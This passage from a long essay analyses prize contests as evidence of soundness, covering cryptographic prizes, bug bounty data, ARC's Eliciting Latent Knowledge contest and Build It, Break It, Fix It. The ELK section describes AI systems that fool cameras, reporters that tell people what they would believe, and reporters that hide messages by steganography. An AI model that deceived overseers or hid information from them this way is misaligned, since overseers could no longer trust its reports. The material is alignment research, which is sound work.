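Suppose the target is as likely to be sound as not, so s = 0.5. If q = 0.1, the result is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9), or about 0.53. If q = 0.9, it is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 0.91. The same silence is nearly worthless in one contest and quite persuasive in the other. Other priors give these results:

| Prior s | q = 0.1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
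| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

An unclaimed prize multiplies the odds that the target is sound by 1/(1 − q), which is 1.1 when q = 0.1 and 10 when q = 0.9. It never lowers the odds, and it leaves them unchanged only when q is zero. Schneier is right that an unclaimed prize proves nothing, but he overstates the case if he means that it is no evidence at all. His practical advice still holds, because a target with a prior of 0.9 that survived a weak contest (q = 0.1) deserves as much trust as one with a prior of 0.5 that survived an excellent contest (q = 0.9). He attributed the public's trust in RSA and the older cipher DES to years of published analysis, which had raised the prior, s, before any contest opened.

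The detection probability is itself a product of three chances:

q = P(a competent analyst engages) × P(he finds the flaw, having engaged) × P(he reports it successfully, having found it).

Weak incentives and undisclosed algorithms reduce the first chance, and a shortage of time or data reduces the second. The third falls when a winner prefers to keep quiet or when the rules exclude their finding. Because the chances multiply, q can be modest even when each of them is fairly high. Three chances of 0.8 give a q of 0.51, which raises a prior of 0.5 to only 0.67. Three equal chances must each be about 0.97 to give a q of 0.9.

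The formula can be applied to Schneier's ten contestants. Suppose each has a 10 per cent chance of finding and reporting a flaw if one exists. If they work independently, the chance q that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or 0.65, and an unclaimed prize raises the probability that the system is secure from 0.5 to 0.74. If they all try the same things, q stays at 0.1 and the probability rises only to 0.53. A sponsor who knows only that ten people entered can't tell which figure applies.

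There is some evidence on the third chance, that of a successful report. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, cite a survey of 1,698 leading researchers on HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties for other organisations. Nearly a quarter had withheld a flaw for fear of legal liability, because the company concerned had no policy for accepting reports. A prize with published terms removes most of that fear, but does less to reduce the temptation to sell the flaw. Sridhar and Ng estimate that financial companies receive about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than comparable firms in other sectors, possibly because researchers sell flaws that criminals can easily turn into money. But financial companies may simply have better security, and according to the abstract, the differences between industries are not significant at the 5 per cent level.

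### What the formula leaves out

In the formula, "sound" can only mean that the target resists the kind of failure the prize pays for. Schneier imagined offering $10,000 to anyone who broke into his house and stole a book. A burglar who failed to get in might still forge the title to the property. Similarly, someone could have been entirely confident that FEAL-8 would withstand NTT's contest and still have had good reason not to use it.

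The formula also assumes that a sound target never produces a winning claim. This was not true of the lowest tier of Poseidon's collision prize, which contestants could win with a generic search. If a sound target might also be claimed, an unclaimed prize is evidence of soundness only to the extent that a flawed target would be more likely to be claimed.

A flaw that somebody has found and kept secret affects the calculation in the same way as one that nobody has found, since both reduce q. But the secret flaw is more dangerous to the people who rely on the target, because an attacker already knows about it. To estimate that danger, a sponsor would need the probability that a hostile person knows of a flaw, which can't be worked out from the probability that the target is sound.

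Finally, q depends on the methods available at the time. Between 1989 and 1991, a contestant working from known plaintext had little chance of breaking FEAL-8 because the attack that would have worked did not yet exist. Anyone who cites an old unclaimed prize as evidence today is relying on the value q had when the prize was open.

### The contests Schneier accepted

Schneier made exceptions, calling the RSA challenges fair and good. He credited their success to researchers' existing interest in factoring, which the prizes only drew attention to. In the formula, the chance that competent people engaged was already high without the money. People kept factoring the RSA numbers after the company withdrew the prizes, which supports his explanation.

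Schneier's own contest for the Twofish cipher seems harder to reconcile with his argument, because by his arithmetic its $10,000 would pay for only two weeks' work. Schneier (1998), in *Announcement*, offered $8,000 for the best published attack and $2,000 for the runner-up, with the designers as judges. The contest used NIST's deadline for first-round comments on the AES candidates and required entries in a format suitable for NIST. The prize did not have to cover the full cost of the work, because analysts could enter what they were already doing for the AES evaluation.

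Fauzan Mirza and Sean Murphy won the Twofish prize with a paper on how the cipher derives its internal keys, according to Schneier on Security's *$10,000 Twofish Cryptanalysis Contest*. The site's main Twofish page congratulates them and states that nobody has successfully cryptanalysed the cipher. The designers of Twofish thus paid a prize on a cipher they still considered unbroken, whereas FEAL's prize went unclaimed even though FEAL was broken.

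Under rules like these, a sponsor learns from the quality of the best attack as well as from whether anybody won. If the best criticism of a cipher is a minor observation by competent people, readers can see what those people examined and how far they got. The designers had a reason to judge attacks minor, but other cryptanalysts could check their judgment because the attacks had to be published. The sponsor would also have learned more from an absence of attacks than in an ordinary contest, because the prizes would go unawarded only if nobody outside the team published a significant new result.

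### What a ladder of prizes adds

A sponsor can also learn about effort by offering several prizes for progressively harder versions of the same problem. When somebody claims an easier prize, the sponsor knows that at least one capable person worked on the problem and was willing to report a result. Contestants claimed twelve of the fifteen prizes in Poseidon's 2025 bounty, so a lack of interest in the programme doesn't explain why the other three went unclaimed. This answers part of Schneier's complaint about unknown effort, provided that the easier prizes require the same skill as the harder ones. A prize that anyone can win with enough computers reveals little about cryptanalytic effort.

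FEAL offers an unusually direct comparison. In 2012 Matsui, who had invented the technique of linear cryptanalysis, announced a new prize of $1,500 for breaking FEAL-8X. He published sets of 2^b known plaintexts, with b up to 20, and promised the money to whoever recovered a key from the smallest set, with ties going to the first. NTT had offered a single amount of data and heard nothing. Matsui (2013), in *The FEAL Cipher Prize Problem*, reported three solutions in the last month before the deadline:

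- 24 July: one group solved the set with b = 20, about a million plaintexts.
- 27 July: a second group solved b = 15, or 32,768 plaintexts.
- 15 August: the first group, Eli Biham and Yaniv Carmeli, solved b = 14, or 16,384 plaintexts, and won.

At Schneier's hourly rate, $1,500 would have paid for twelve hours of work. Two groups competed for it anyway, which supports his view that good cryptanalysts seldom work for prize money. It also weakens his conclusion, because a small prize can evidently attract serious work on a problem that specialists find interesting. The graded prize was not the only reason for the better response, since linear cryptanalysis did not yet exist when NTT ran its contest.

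Matsui learned much more from the claims than he could have from silence. He knew that at least two capable groups had attacked the cipher, and that neither had submitted a solution with fewer than 2^14 plaintexts by the deadline. He could reasonably have inferred that breaking the cipher with fewer plaintexts was difficult using the methods of 2013, but not that it was safe against such attacks. Within three years, Sakikoyama and colleagues published an attack that used one-sixteenth as much data.

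A ladder tends to measure progress with existing methods. In another reply headed *Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests*, Cordian argued that sponsors intend this. A company wants to know what current techniques can do to its cipher, but has almost no interest in paying for research that would destroy it. He observed that factoring contests offer a few thousand dollars for a number slightly larger than the last one, rather than $10 million for a revolutionary algorithm and a 500-digit key.

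A new idea can therefore break a harder instance without gradual progress through the easier ones, as Castryck and Decru's did in Microsoft's SIKE challenge. The earlier claim of the prize for the easier instance was good evidence that capable people were trying, and the long gap afterwards was evidence about the limits of the methods they had. Neither was much evidence about an attack based on a theorem that nobody had yet applied to the scheme.

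The limitation is clearer when some flaws are harder to detect than others. Suppose a flawed target is equally likely to have a flaw that known methods can expose or one that takes a new idea to find. Contestants detect the first kind with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, so the average q is 0.5. If no one claims the prize, the probability that the target is sound rises from 0.5 to 0.67. Flaws that need a new idea now account for nine-tenths of the remaining 0.33 probability that the target is flawed. If the prize goes unclaimed for a second, identical period, the probability of soundness rises to only 0.71. It would have risen to 0.80 if every flaw had a detection probability of 0.5.

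### Evidence from bug bounties

There are too few cryptographic prizes to estimate how q changes with the number of contestants or the size of the reward. Bug bounties provide much more data, but they cover products with many flaws, each rewarded separately. Someone looking for a single flaw in a fixed scheme, which may have none, runs a greater risk of earning nothing.

In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) examined 35 public programmes on HackerOne. The number of bugs found grew as the number of researchers to the power 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.1 times as many discoveries. But a researcher's chance of reaching a k-th bug in the same programme fell as k^−1.85, while their cumulative reward rose only as k^1.40, so their expected payoff declined as they continued. Maillart and colleagues take this as support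 for the idea that each person has a particular set of skills and exhausts what those skills can uncover. For a prize sponsor, this suggests that ten different analysts are worth more than one analyst working ten times as long. The direction of cause is less certain, because researchers may also gather where bugs are plentiful.

Discoveries are also concentrated early in a programme. Maillart and colleagues found that the discovery rate fell roughly as t^−0.4, where t is the time since launch. Total discoveries therefore grow as t^0.6, so a programme that runs four times as long produces about 2.3 times as many. Sridhar and Ng, using HackerOne data from 2014 to 2020, likewise found that older programmes received fewer valid reports. A relatively old programme received 2.56 fewer a month than a relatively young one, against a median of four. Some of this decline must occur because easy bugs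 are removed, which would not happen with a fixed target, but some may occur because researchers move on. If attention to a prize fades in the same way, its fourth year adds less to q than its first.

The two studies differ on whether programmes compete for researchers' time. Maillart and colleagues found that new programmes drew reports away from existing ones. Sridhar and Ng, using a larger dataset that included private programmes, found no statistically significant effect.

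The effect of money depends on which discoveries are counted. Sridhar and Ng estimated an elasticity of between 0.1 and 0.2, so a 10 per cent increase in the average bounty brought only 1 or 2 per cent more valid reports. Doubling it would bring perhaps 7 to 15 per cent more. They concluded that researchers work largely for reasons other than money, such as reputation and experience, as Schneier had said of cryptanalysts. But they could not separate serious bugs from trivial ones, and acknowledged that this probably made the estimate too low. HackerOne managers also told them that the best researchers responded more to the size of the bounty than beginners did.

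Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, were able to separate them. In July 2024 Google raised its maximum reward for bugs in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010, leaving rewards for the lowest tier unchanged. Wang and colleagues, most of them at Google, compared the bugs reported before and after the change:

| Bugs reported to Google | Change after July 2024 | Estimated elasticity (95% interval) |
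|---|---|---|
| All | 12.9 more a month, or 37% | not given |
| In the most sensitive systems | 3.0 more a month | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |
| In reports of exceptional quality | from 1.5 to 4.7 a month | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| Of high or critical severity | from 9.9 to 15.3 a month | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |

The intervals are wide because valuable bugs are rare. When Wang and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the July change from other trends, they found a statistically significant increase for the most sensitive systems but could not rule out zero effect across all bugs combined. Two other Google programmes whose rewards stayed the same showed no significant change.

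After the rewards increased, roughly as many people as before submitted a first report each month, but these newcomers included a small group who were unusually productive, and experienced participants found more of the valuable bugs. This qualifies Schneier's third premise. Extra money may raise q considerably without attracting many more contestants, if it attracts the few people who can find a serious flaw. The number of entrants is therefore a poor guide to q.

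Maillart and colleagues used records of paid bounties, which leave out people who searched and found nothing. A sponsor interpreting an unclaimed prize needs to know about those people. Recipients of research grants, such as the ones the Ethereum Foundation awarded alongside its Poseidon bounties, provide some of that information because they report what they tried even when they fail to break the target.

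## Prizes for proposed solutions in the eliciting-latent-knowledge contest

Everyone who entered ARC's 2022 contest had to submit a written proposal for training a model to answer honestly. This let ARC see what people had tried, which a sponsor usually can't do when a breaker prize goes unclaimed. ARC received 197 proposals, and *ELK prize results* explains how about 90 per cent of them could fail.

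### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary building called the SmartVault to explain the problem. The building is full of sensors and machinery that protect a diamond. The controls are too complicated for a person, so an AI operates them. Its main part is a *predictor*, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI runs many action sequences through the predictor, scores the predicted footage by how good it would look to a person, and carries out the highest-scoring sequence.

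Such a system may select a plan that lets a robber take the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, because the predicted footage still shows a diamond on its pedestal. But the predictor could hardly have got that footage right without accounting for the picture, so its internal calculations must contain information about the theft, which is the latent knowledge ARC wants to elicit.

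The developers therefore add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in ordinary language. They train it on cases simple enough that people can be sure of the answers, and hope it will also answer honestly when people can't follow what happened.

At least two very different reporters would do perfectly in that training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's information about the vault into human terms and answers from that. A *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted footage, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that person's answer. Asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, they would answer as follows:

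| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the robber | the diamond | yes | yes |
| The robber takes the diamond in plain view | an empty pedestal | no | no |
| The robber takes the diamond and puts up a picture of it | the diamond | no | yes |

The direct translator and the human simulator give different answers only when the picture fools the observer. The training data contain no correctly labelled cases of this kind, because the picture would fool the labellers too. Both reporters therefore get the same training score, and the data give no reason to expect training to produce the direct translator. If people mislabel even a few cases, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces their mistakes.

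### How the builder and the breaker play

ARC searches for a solution by playing a game with two roles. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a possible world in which it might fail. The builder then says which reporter he hopes training will produce in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter it could produce instead. If the builder shows that the breaker's scenario is implausible or contradicts itself, the breaker has to find another one. Otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy.

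The breaker's scenarios usually assume that the predictor and the human both reason with a *Bayes net*, a network of linked facts in which each fact's probability depends on the facts that lead to it. The predictor's network might record what is at every point in space, while the human's has a single entry for the diamond's location. An honest reporter would search the points for the diamond and fill in the human's entry. Christiano and colleagues accept that any real model will reason in a messier way, but argue that a predictor could still work like this, at least in part, and that a strategy must work if it does, however unlikely that is.

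"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" limits what the breaker may claim. In the breaker's scenario, the model must understand the question, give an unambiguously wrong answer, and know that the answer is wrong. The report also excludes contrived failures, such as a reporter that answers correctly except in the year 2022, when it says "banana", on the expectation that ordinary training techniques will prevent them.

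Christiano and colleagues play several rounds themselves. The builder's first improvement is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label the footage. He knows which tricks he used, so a reporter that imitates a deceived observer will now get some answers wrong. The breaker replies with a reporter that makes the best possible inferences using human concepts, like an observer who checks for all hundred software flaws a human operator might have exploited. This reporter answers correctly whenever a person devised the trick, but fails when the AI system exploits a property of transistors that no person knows about.

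Next, the builder has AI assistants help people do science, so that people learn about such properties too. The breaker replies that gradient descent, the automatic process of small adjustments that produces a neural network, may acquire some knowledge with far less computation than any process that people can follow. This counts as a failure because ARC wants a method that takes only slightly more computation than training the system without it. If making systems honest took much more computation, developers would still have a reason to build dishonest ones.

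The builder can try to close that gap by having people adopt whichever network an automated search finds best at predicting the footage. But that network may have no entry for "diamond" or "robber". People could then use it to predict footage without being able to say whether anyone had stolen anything. ARC calls this an *ontology mismatch*, and all the counterexamples in the contest rules depend on one.

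Christiano and colleagues reject a strategy if it fails in even one improbable scenario, because they fear a method that works for AI systems of roughly human ability could stop working soon afterwards, leaving too little time to develop another. They also think this strict standard speeds up research, since they can test an idea against a simplified example in conversation instead of waiting for an experiment.

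### What the contest paid for

ARC offered three levels of prize:

- $5,000 for any proposal that, in ARC's opinion, handled every counterexample it had described so far, so that a breaker would have to specify something new about the scenario to defeat it.
- $50,000 for a proposal that ARC had not considered and that either seemed sufficiently promising or required a new idea to break.
- Intermediate amounts for promising ideas that ARC had already considered, and for proposals that came with a novel counterexample, clarified the problem or were interesting in some other way.

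The rules did not define the difference between a new idea and a new detail in the scenario, though much of the prize money depended on it.

The existing counterexamples together described an imagined world with nine features. A proposal had to work in that world or show that some of the features were impossible or inconsistent. Six concern the networks. Translating honestly from the predictor's network to the human's can be arbitrarily complicated and require arbitrarily much computation, whereas imitating a person is simple and quick. Rewarding the simplest or fastest reporter would therefore favour one that imitates a person over one that translates honestly. The predictor's network is much larger than the human's, yet it may have a shorter description, as when a few physical laws govern an enormous simulation. The model may also be able to predict what a person will believe before it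 has worked out the truth.

The remaining features concern tampering. The predictor can correctly predict tampering that looks entirely innocent to people, and people may have no way of discovering it afterwards. Undetectable tampering may also have nothing recognisably in common with the detectable kind, in which case a developer can't rely on training the reporter with clumsy attempts at tampering to make it detect sophisticated ones.

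ARC warned entrants that, whatever the training procedure rewards, the breaker will probably imagine a model that chooses its answers to obtain that reward. ARC also doubted that better training data alone could solve ELK. It expected a solution to reward or penalise something about the model's internal structure as well as its answers.

ARC could add counterexamples while the contest was open, so late entrants might face a harder test than early ones. It had already given four people a total of $11,000 for earlier proposals and added the counterexamples that defeated them to its list. If several entrants submitted similar ideas, ARC might publish the idea with a counterexample that later entries would also have to address.

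The contest also paid for some breaking. An entrant could describe a broad approach to ELK and present a new counterexample showing that the whole approach was hopeless. ARC wanted to support people while they learned the problem well enough to contribute, so it would pay for ideas it had already had and ideas the entrant had just refuted.

### Making the reporter useful to another AI

The most popular winning idea grew out of a simpler one that fails. The direct translator's answers vary with what actually happens in the vault, while the human simulator's vary only with what appears on camera, so a developer might reward reporters whose answers vary more. But when the footage is consistent with several possible worlds, a human simulator can easily vary its answers by picking one of those worlds at random, using numbers from the predictor's internal calculations as the source of randomness,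 and answering as though that world were real. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so the best proposals of this simpler kind received only honourable mentions.

Random answers vary but are of little use, so many entrants proposed rewarding usefulness. The developer trains an auxiliary AI to perform some task using the reporter's answers, most commonly guessing the predictor's internal calculations, and rewards the reporter more the better the auxiliary AI does. An honest answer about the theft should help with that task. A randomly chosen answer may in principle contain the same information, but too scrambled for an auxiliary AI with limited computing power to recover.

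ARC's first counterexample was simple *steganography*, hiding one message inside another. A reporter can tell people whatever they would believe and still help the auxiliary AI through its choice of words. If an answer has eight equally natural phrasings, the choice among them can convey three bits, as much as three yes-or-no answers. A hundred such answers can convey 300 bits without changing what any of them means to a person.

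A reporter can also convey information through its answers to questions that people can't answer. If the honest answer to such a question is "yes" nine times out of ten, it conveys about half a bit on average. An answer that the reporter is free to make up can convey a whole bit, because people can't correct it. A dishonest reporter could therefore earn more than an honest one.

Entrants proposed two main kinds of fix. One kept phrasing from conveying information, either by stripping out the wording or by asking only questions with a few permitted answers. The other checked the answers against one another. For example, if a reporter answers that the robber left through the window, its description of the window must be consistent with that, so it can't generate each answer separately. These restrictions might make the hidden code much harder to compute.

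To defeat the improved version, ARC described a reporter that hides its message in its choice of an imaginary world. Its answers pass the consistency checks because they all describe the same world, and they match the footage because the reporter considers only worlds that fit it. The reporter can set any fact unrelated to the other questions, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon, to whatever the message requires. Entrants could ban obviously irrelevant questions, but where tampering is possible, the footage also leaves many relevant facts open, including whether anyone tampered. The reporter would then answer that question, the most important one, to fit its message.

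ARC admitted that encoding a message in this way might take too much computation, so its counterexample had to assume that the reporter could do it efficiently. ARC considered this a substantive extra assumption, and proposals that forced ARC to make it won prizes of at least $5,000. Proposals that simple steganography could defeat received $1,000, because ARC believed that a reporter could almost always hide information in its wording or in answers that nobody could check. ARC could describe how both kinds of proposal would fail, but it awarded more when it had to assume more to do so.

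### The other winning ideas

ARC placed six other ideas in its prize category and described a way for each to fail:

| Training strategy | ARC's counterexample |
|---|---|
| Penalise a reporter if its answers change greatly when the predictor's internal state changes only slightly | The predictor may store facts as sentences, so that inserting the word "not" is a small change with a large effect on the truth |
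| Penalise a reporter for using many parts of the predictor's internal state | Working out what a person will believe may require fewer parts than working out the truth |
| Compress the predictor's state until it can answer questions but no longer reveals what a person would believe | The compression step may itself imitate a person and keep only that person's conclusions |
| Alter the predictor until the reporter changes one answer, then have a person check that its other answers still make sense | The reporter may treat a tiny alteration as a coded instruction, and answer as a person would who had been told of the change |
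| Train a series of reporters for gradually more capable predictors, so that each needs only a small adjustment | The predictor may develop an entirely new way of predicting, and imitating a person may be simpler than learning to translate it |
| Let the predictor save work by describing the situation to an AI that reasons in human terms | The predictor may describe a fictitious world containing a computer that is running whatever calculation it needs done |

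The counterexample about sentences is convincing because it describes an ordinary way to store information. The one about compression is more doubtful, since the simplest version would have to list every possible world, and ARC did not know whether the calculation was feasible. ARC conceded that the strategy seems to make a dishonest reporter's job harder. The strategy still counts as defeated, because ARC could imagine settings in which some shortcut allows the calculation to be done with little computation.

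ARC also had trouble deciding what counted as a new counterexample. Its original report described a reporter that goes wrong because it can predict a person's belief before it can determine the truth. Some strategies that penalise a reporter for using many parts of the predictor fail for almost the same reason. ARC said the two counterexamples were technically different but identical in structure, so it was unclear whether those proposals deserved a prize. It mostly avoided having to decide, because most of the proposals had other features that required a more complex counterexample.

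### The results

Halfway through the contest, ARC announced $70,000 in prizes after evaluating 30 distinct proposals submitted before 14 January, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. Sam Marks received $20,000, and ARC later credited him with the idea of penalising abrupt changes in a reporter's answers. ARC would have awarded another $15,000 to Holden Karnofsky, but he was ineligible because he was on its board.

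ARC received 197 proposals in all. It awarded 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000, but none of $50,000, and gave 24 proposals honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. The prizes averaged about $7,800, so most were probably at or near the minimum.

ARC said it was surprised by the number and quality of the submissions, and that several contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples it had not seen before. But most submissions explored approaches it had already considered, and it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. The summary of results covers about nine-tenths of the submissions under sixteen headings. When ARC listed the winners by idea, it credited sixteen people or teams with the idea of making the reporter useful to another AI, and gave thirteen credits for all the other ideas on the list combined.

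Schneier asked whether entrants in a cracking contest all try the same things. Many entrants in ARC's contest did, which ARC could see from their proposals. The number of distinct ideas is therefore a better measure of how thoroughly they explored possible solutions than the number of proposals, which was 197.

### What a winning proposal is evidence of

A $5,000 prize for clearing ARC's bar meant only that ARC judged the strategy to handle every counterexample listed at the time. ARC published a new counterexample to each family of winning proposals in the post announcing the results. An ELK prize is therefore not evidence that a training strategy produces honest answers.

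The prize is better evidence about ARC's list of counterexamples. It indicates that ARC had not yet described enough of them to rule out the strategy, and that the entrant understood the listed ones well enough to find a way around them. Evidence of that understanding was also useful to ARC, which wanted people who could contribute to the research.

A winning proposal may also narrow the conditions under which a known failure occurs. Suppose the old counterexample to a strategy requires assumption A, and a revised version fails only if a further assumption B also holds. The probability of the known failure then falls from P(A) to P(A) × P(B given A), for example from 0.5 to 0.1 if B has a probability of 0.2 when A is true. This reduction would matter to a developer choosing between two imperfect methods, but it does not count under ARC's standard, because any failing case still defeats a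 strategy. The calculation also covers only the known failure, and the revision may have introduced others.

Under the rules, ARC could award an intermediate prize for a new counterexample or a clearer account of the problem, even if the entry had no strategy that survived the listed counterexamples. The size of a prize alone therefore doesn't show what ARC valued in the entry.

ARC warned that it had made many "fuzzy judgment calls", that its standards had differed slightly between the two halves of the contest, and that it had no doubt made many mistakes, which it did not plan to correct because it had limited time. It also said that many interesting submissions had not met the condition for a prize, so losing was not a consistent sign that an idea lacked value. A mistaken award is harder to detect here than in the RSA challenge, because someone would have to reread the proposal and decide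 whether ARC's new counterexample really differed from the old ones.

### ELK and ARC's contests since 2022

None of ARC's three posts about the contest announces a larger follow-up prize. In its post on the first round, ARC said that it did not plan to spend time on proposals submitted after 15 February, but that people could email promising ones, which it might consider for a prize.

Other researchers began to study ELK experimentally. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a project on the problem at EleutherAI, an AI research group. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to make systematic errors only when the question contained the name "Bob". They fitted linear probes, which are simple formulas that read an answer from a model's internal activity. The probes usually recovered the correct answer even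 when the model's output was false, especially when they read from the middle layers.

Unlike ARC's breaker, Mallen and colleagues could measure how often their method succeeded, because they knew the correct answers and had created the errors themselves. Their result is evidence that knowledge can still be read from inside a model that gives wrong answers. It does not rule out the scenario that worried ARC, in which the model's concepts don't match human ones and nobody can supply the correct answers.

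After the contest, ARC turned to more mathematical questions and published *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, a paper on an open problem that it described as central to its approach to ELK. The presumption is that two quantities are unrelated unless someone gives a reason to think otherwise. ARC wanted efficient *heuristic estimators*, procedures that make a reasonable estimate without a proof and revise it when given a new argument.

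That work led to a second contest in 2023. ARC's *Prizes for matrix completion problems* offered $5,000 for a solution to either of two problems about filling in a table of numbers from only some of its entries. The contest ran for three months. ARC would also consider smaller prizes for partial progress or for anything that helped it realise it should give up. These problems were much more precise than ELK. One of them specified which entries the completed table had to match and how computation time could grow with the table's size, so a mathematician could check a claimed solution without asking what ARC would accept.

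Nobody submitted a complete solution. ARC's *Matrix completion prize results* reports three partial prizes of $500 and says the main lesson was that the problems were hard and that ARC was probably not overlooking a simple solution. This is like inferring from an unclaimed breaker prize that a system has no flaw. Both inferences depend on the chance that the contest would have found a solution or flaw if one existed. A prize of $5,000 over three months may make that chance small, so ARC's conclusion is weak if few capable people spent much time on the problems.

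ARC wanted solutions whose computation grew with the logarithm of the required precision, so that each additional decimal digit would add a fixed amount of work. It guessed that a weaker kind of solution was possible, in which computation grows polynomially with the precision and each digit multiplies the work by a constant. *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems* (Angell, 2024) presented solutions of the weaker kind in January 2024, after the contest had closed.

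ARC later described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a neural network produces its outputs, with formal verification, which proves that a system has some property. Its most recent contest concerns an early step toward that. ARC launched it in 2026 with AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning competitions, and *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* promised a prize pool of at least $100,000 for the later rounds.

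Contestants receive the weights of a neural network, the numbers that determine what it computes, and must estimate each neuron's average activity. The obvious method is to run the network on many random inputs and average the results, but halving the mean squared error requires twice as many inputs. ARC wants methods that examine the weights and get closer to the true average with the same amount of computation. Contestants submit a program, which is ranked mainly by its mean squared error for the network's final layer. The organisers then rerun each team's chosen entry privately to determine the final ranking. AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open* lists 19 September 2026 as the deadline for the second phase.

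This is a builder prize scored like a benchmark prize. ARC no longer has to invent a counterexample to each proposal, because the error shows how well a method works on the test networks. But a program can score well without adding to ARC's understanding, for example by using constants its author tuned by trial and error. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* therefore set aside $10,000 in the first phase and $20,000 in the second for the method that most improves that understanding, again at ARC's discretion. There is also a little money for finding flaws. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* said that reports of problems with the scoring software might count towards community prizes of $500 to $5,000.

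The contest is still far from the SmartVault problem because its networks have random weights, so they have learned nothing that a reporter could reveal. According to AIcrowd, the ultimate goal is to develop such methods for trained networks, which is remarkably hard. ARC's own methods already beat sampling on wide random networks but break down as layers are added.

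## Who has to find the flaws

In every contest of this kind, somebody has to argue that a design works and somebody has to search for cases in which it fails. The proposer nearly always makes the argument. The rules can assign the search to the organisers, the proposer, outside breakers or rival builders, who have different reasons to search hard and to stop.

### Four places for the search to fall

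ARC did most of the searching for flaws in the ELK contest. An organiser's team has limited hours, so each entry gets less scrutiny as a contest becomes more popular. A team with 400 hours could spend two hours on each of 200 proposals, but only 24 minutes on each of 1,000. Many entrants had the same idea, which saved ARC some work because one counterexample could rule out a whole family of proposals. But even with more hours, a team would miss a flaw that none of its members could imagine.

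ARC made proposers do part of the search by requiring each strategy to survive the counterexamples ARC had already listed. Entrants had a strong reason to check their strategies against the list, but much less reason to look for other flaws. If an entrant kept attacking a strategy that had passed and found nothing, his prize would probably be no larger. If he found a flaw, he would have spoiled an entry that might have won, although ARC's rules let him submit the flaw as well and hope for an intermediate award. This weak incentive wastes proposers' knowledge, since they often know their designs' weak points better than anyone else.

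A breaker prize leaves the search for flaws to outsiders and pays only those who find them. Sherlock's *The Ethereum Fusaka Audit Contest* invited people to look for flaws in an Ethereum upgrade, and its prize pot depended on the worst flaw anyone found: $50,000 for low severity, $200,000 for medium, $500,000 for high and $2 million for critical. Someone who studied the code throughout the contest and correctly concluded that it had no serious flaws would have earned nothing for that conclusion. Such searches usually go unrecorded, so the next person may spend weeks on the same dead ends.

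The remaining option is to have builders attack one another's designs. They have already worked on the problem, so they know which shortcuts are tempting and where a design is likely to fail. A group based mainly at the University of Maryland tried this with programmers.

### Build It, Break It, Fix It

*Build It, Break It, Fix It* (2020) describes three programming contests that Parker, Hicks and colleagues ran in 2015 and 2016, with 156 teams in all. In one, the task was to build an art gallery's visitor log that an intruder could neither read nor alter. In another, it was to build a cash machine and a bank that could communicate safely over a network controlled by an attacker. In the third, it was to build a data server that let users see only what they had permission to see.

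Each contest had three phases of about two weeks. In the build-it phase, teams wrote a program to a published specification. The program had to pass the organisers' correctness tests to qualify, and it earned extra points for speed and sometimes for optional features. In the break-it phase, teams could download the source code of every qualifying program and submit test cases that made it fail. In the fix-it phase, builders repaired their programs. If one repair dealt with several reports, the organisers treated them as a single flaw and deducted points only once.

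Software did most of the judging. The organisers wrote their own version of each program, called the oracle, and accepted a report of an ordinary bug only if the oracle passed the breaker's test and the program under attack failed it. Breakers also had to demonstrate security flaws with a working attack. In the bank contest, a breaker supplied a program that sat between the cash machine and the bank and could read, change or repeat their messages. In one attack, this program recorded an encrypted deposit message and sent it again, so the bank credited the account twice. The final balance differed from the oracle's, which proved the flaw without anyone having to assess the breaker's explanation.

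A security flaw cost the builder 100 points, a crash caused by unsafe use of memory cost 50 and an ordinary bug cost 25. Whoever found the flaw gained the same number of points, and teams that found the same flaw shared them equally. Parker and colleagues illustrate the scoring with three imaginary teams:

| Team | Build score before attack | Flaw found in its program | Final build score | Break score |
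|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | a security flaw, found by Teams 2 and 3 | 200 | 100, for the flaw in Team 3's program |
| 2 | 315 | an ordinary bug, found by Team 3 | 290 | 50, for half of the flaw in Team 1's program |
| 3 | 250 | a security flaw, found by Team 1 | 150 | 75, for the other half and Team 2's bug |

Team 2 has the best build score and Team 1 the best break score. The organisers gave separate prizes for building and breaking, so a team could win either prize without doing well at the other task.

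This scoring gave builders a reason to look for flaws in their own work that the published tests missed, because any they left in could lose them points later. It also made breakers spread out, since a team earned more for a flaw that others had missed than for one that everybody found. A cap on the number of reports against each program also pushed teams to examine many programs.

The attacks showed that scoring builders only on the organisers' tests would have favoured the programs most likely to be insecure. Before the break-it phase, teams that wrote in C or C++ scored between 113 and 133 points more than teams using other kinds of language, mainly because their programs ran faster. Breakers then found security flaws in 17 of the 21 C and C++ programs. With other factors held equal, the odds of a security flaw were about eleven times as high in C and C++ programs as in programs written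 in statically typed languages such as Java.

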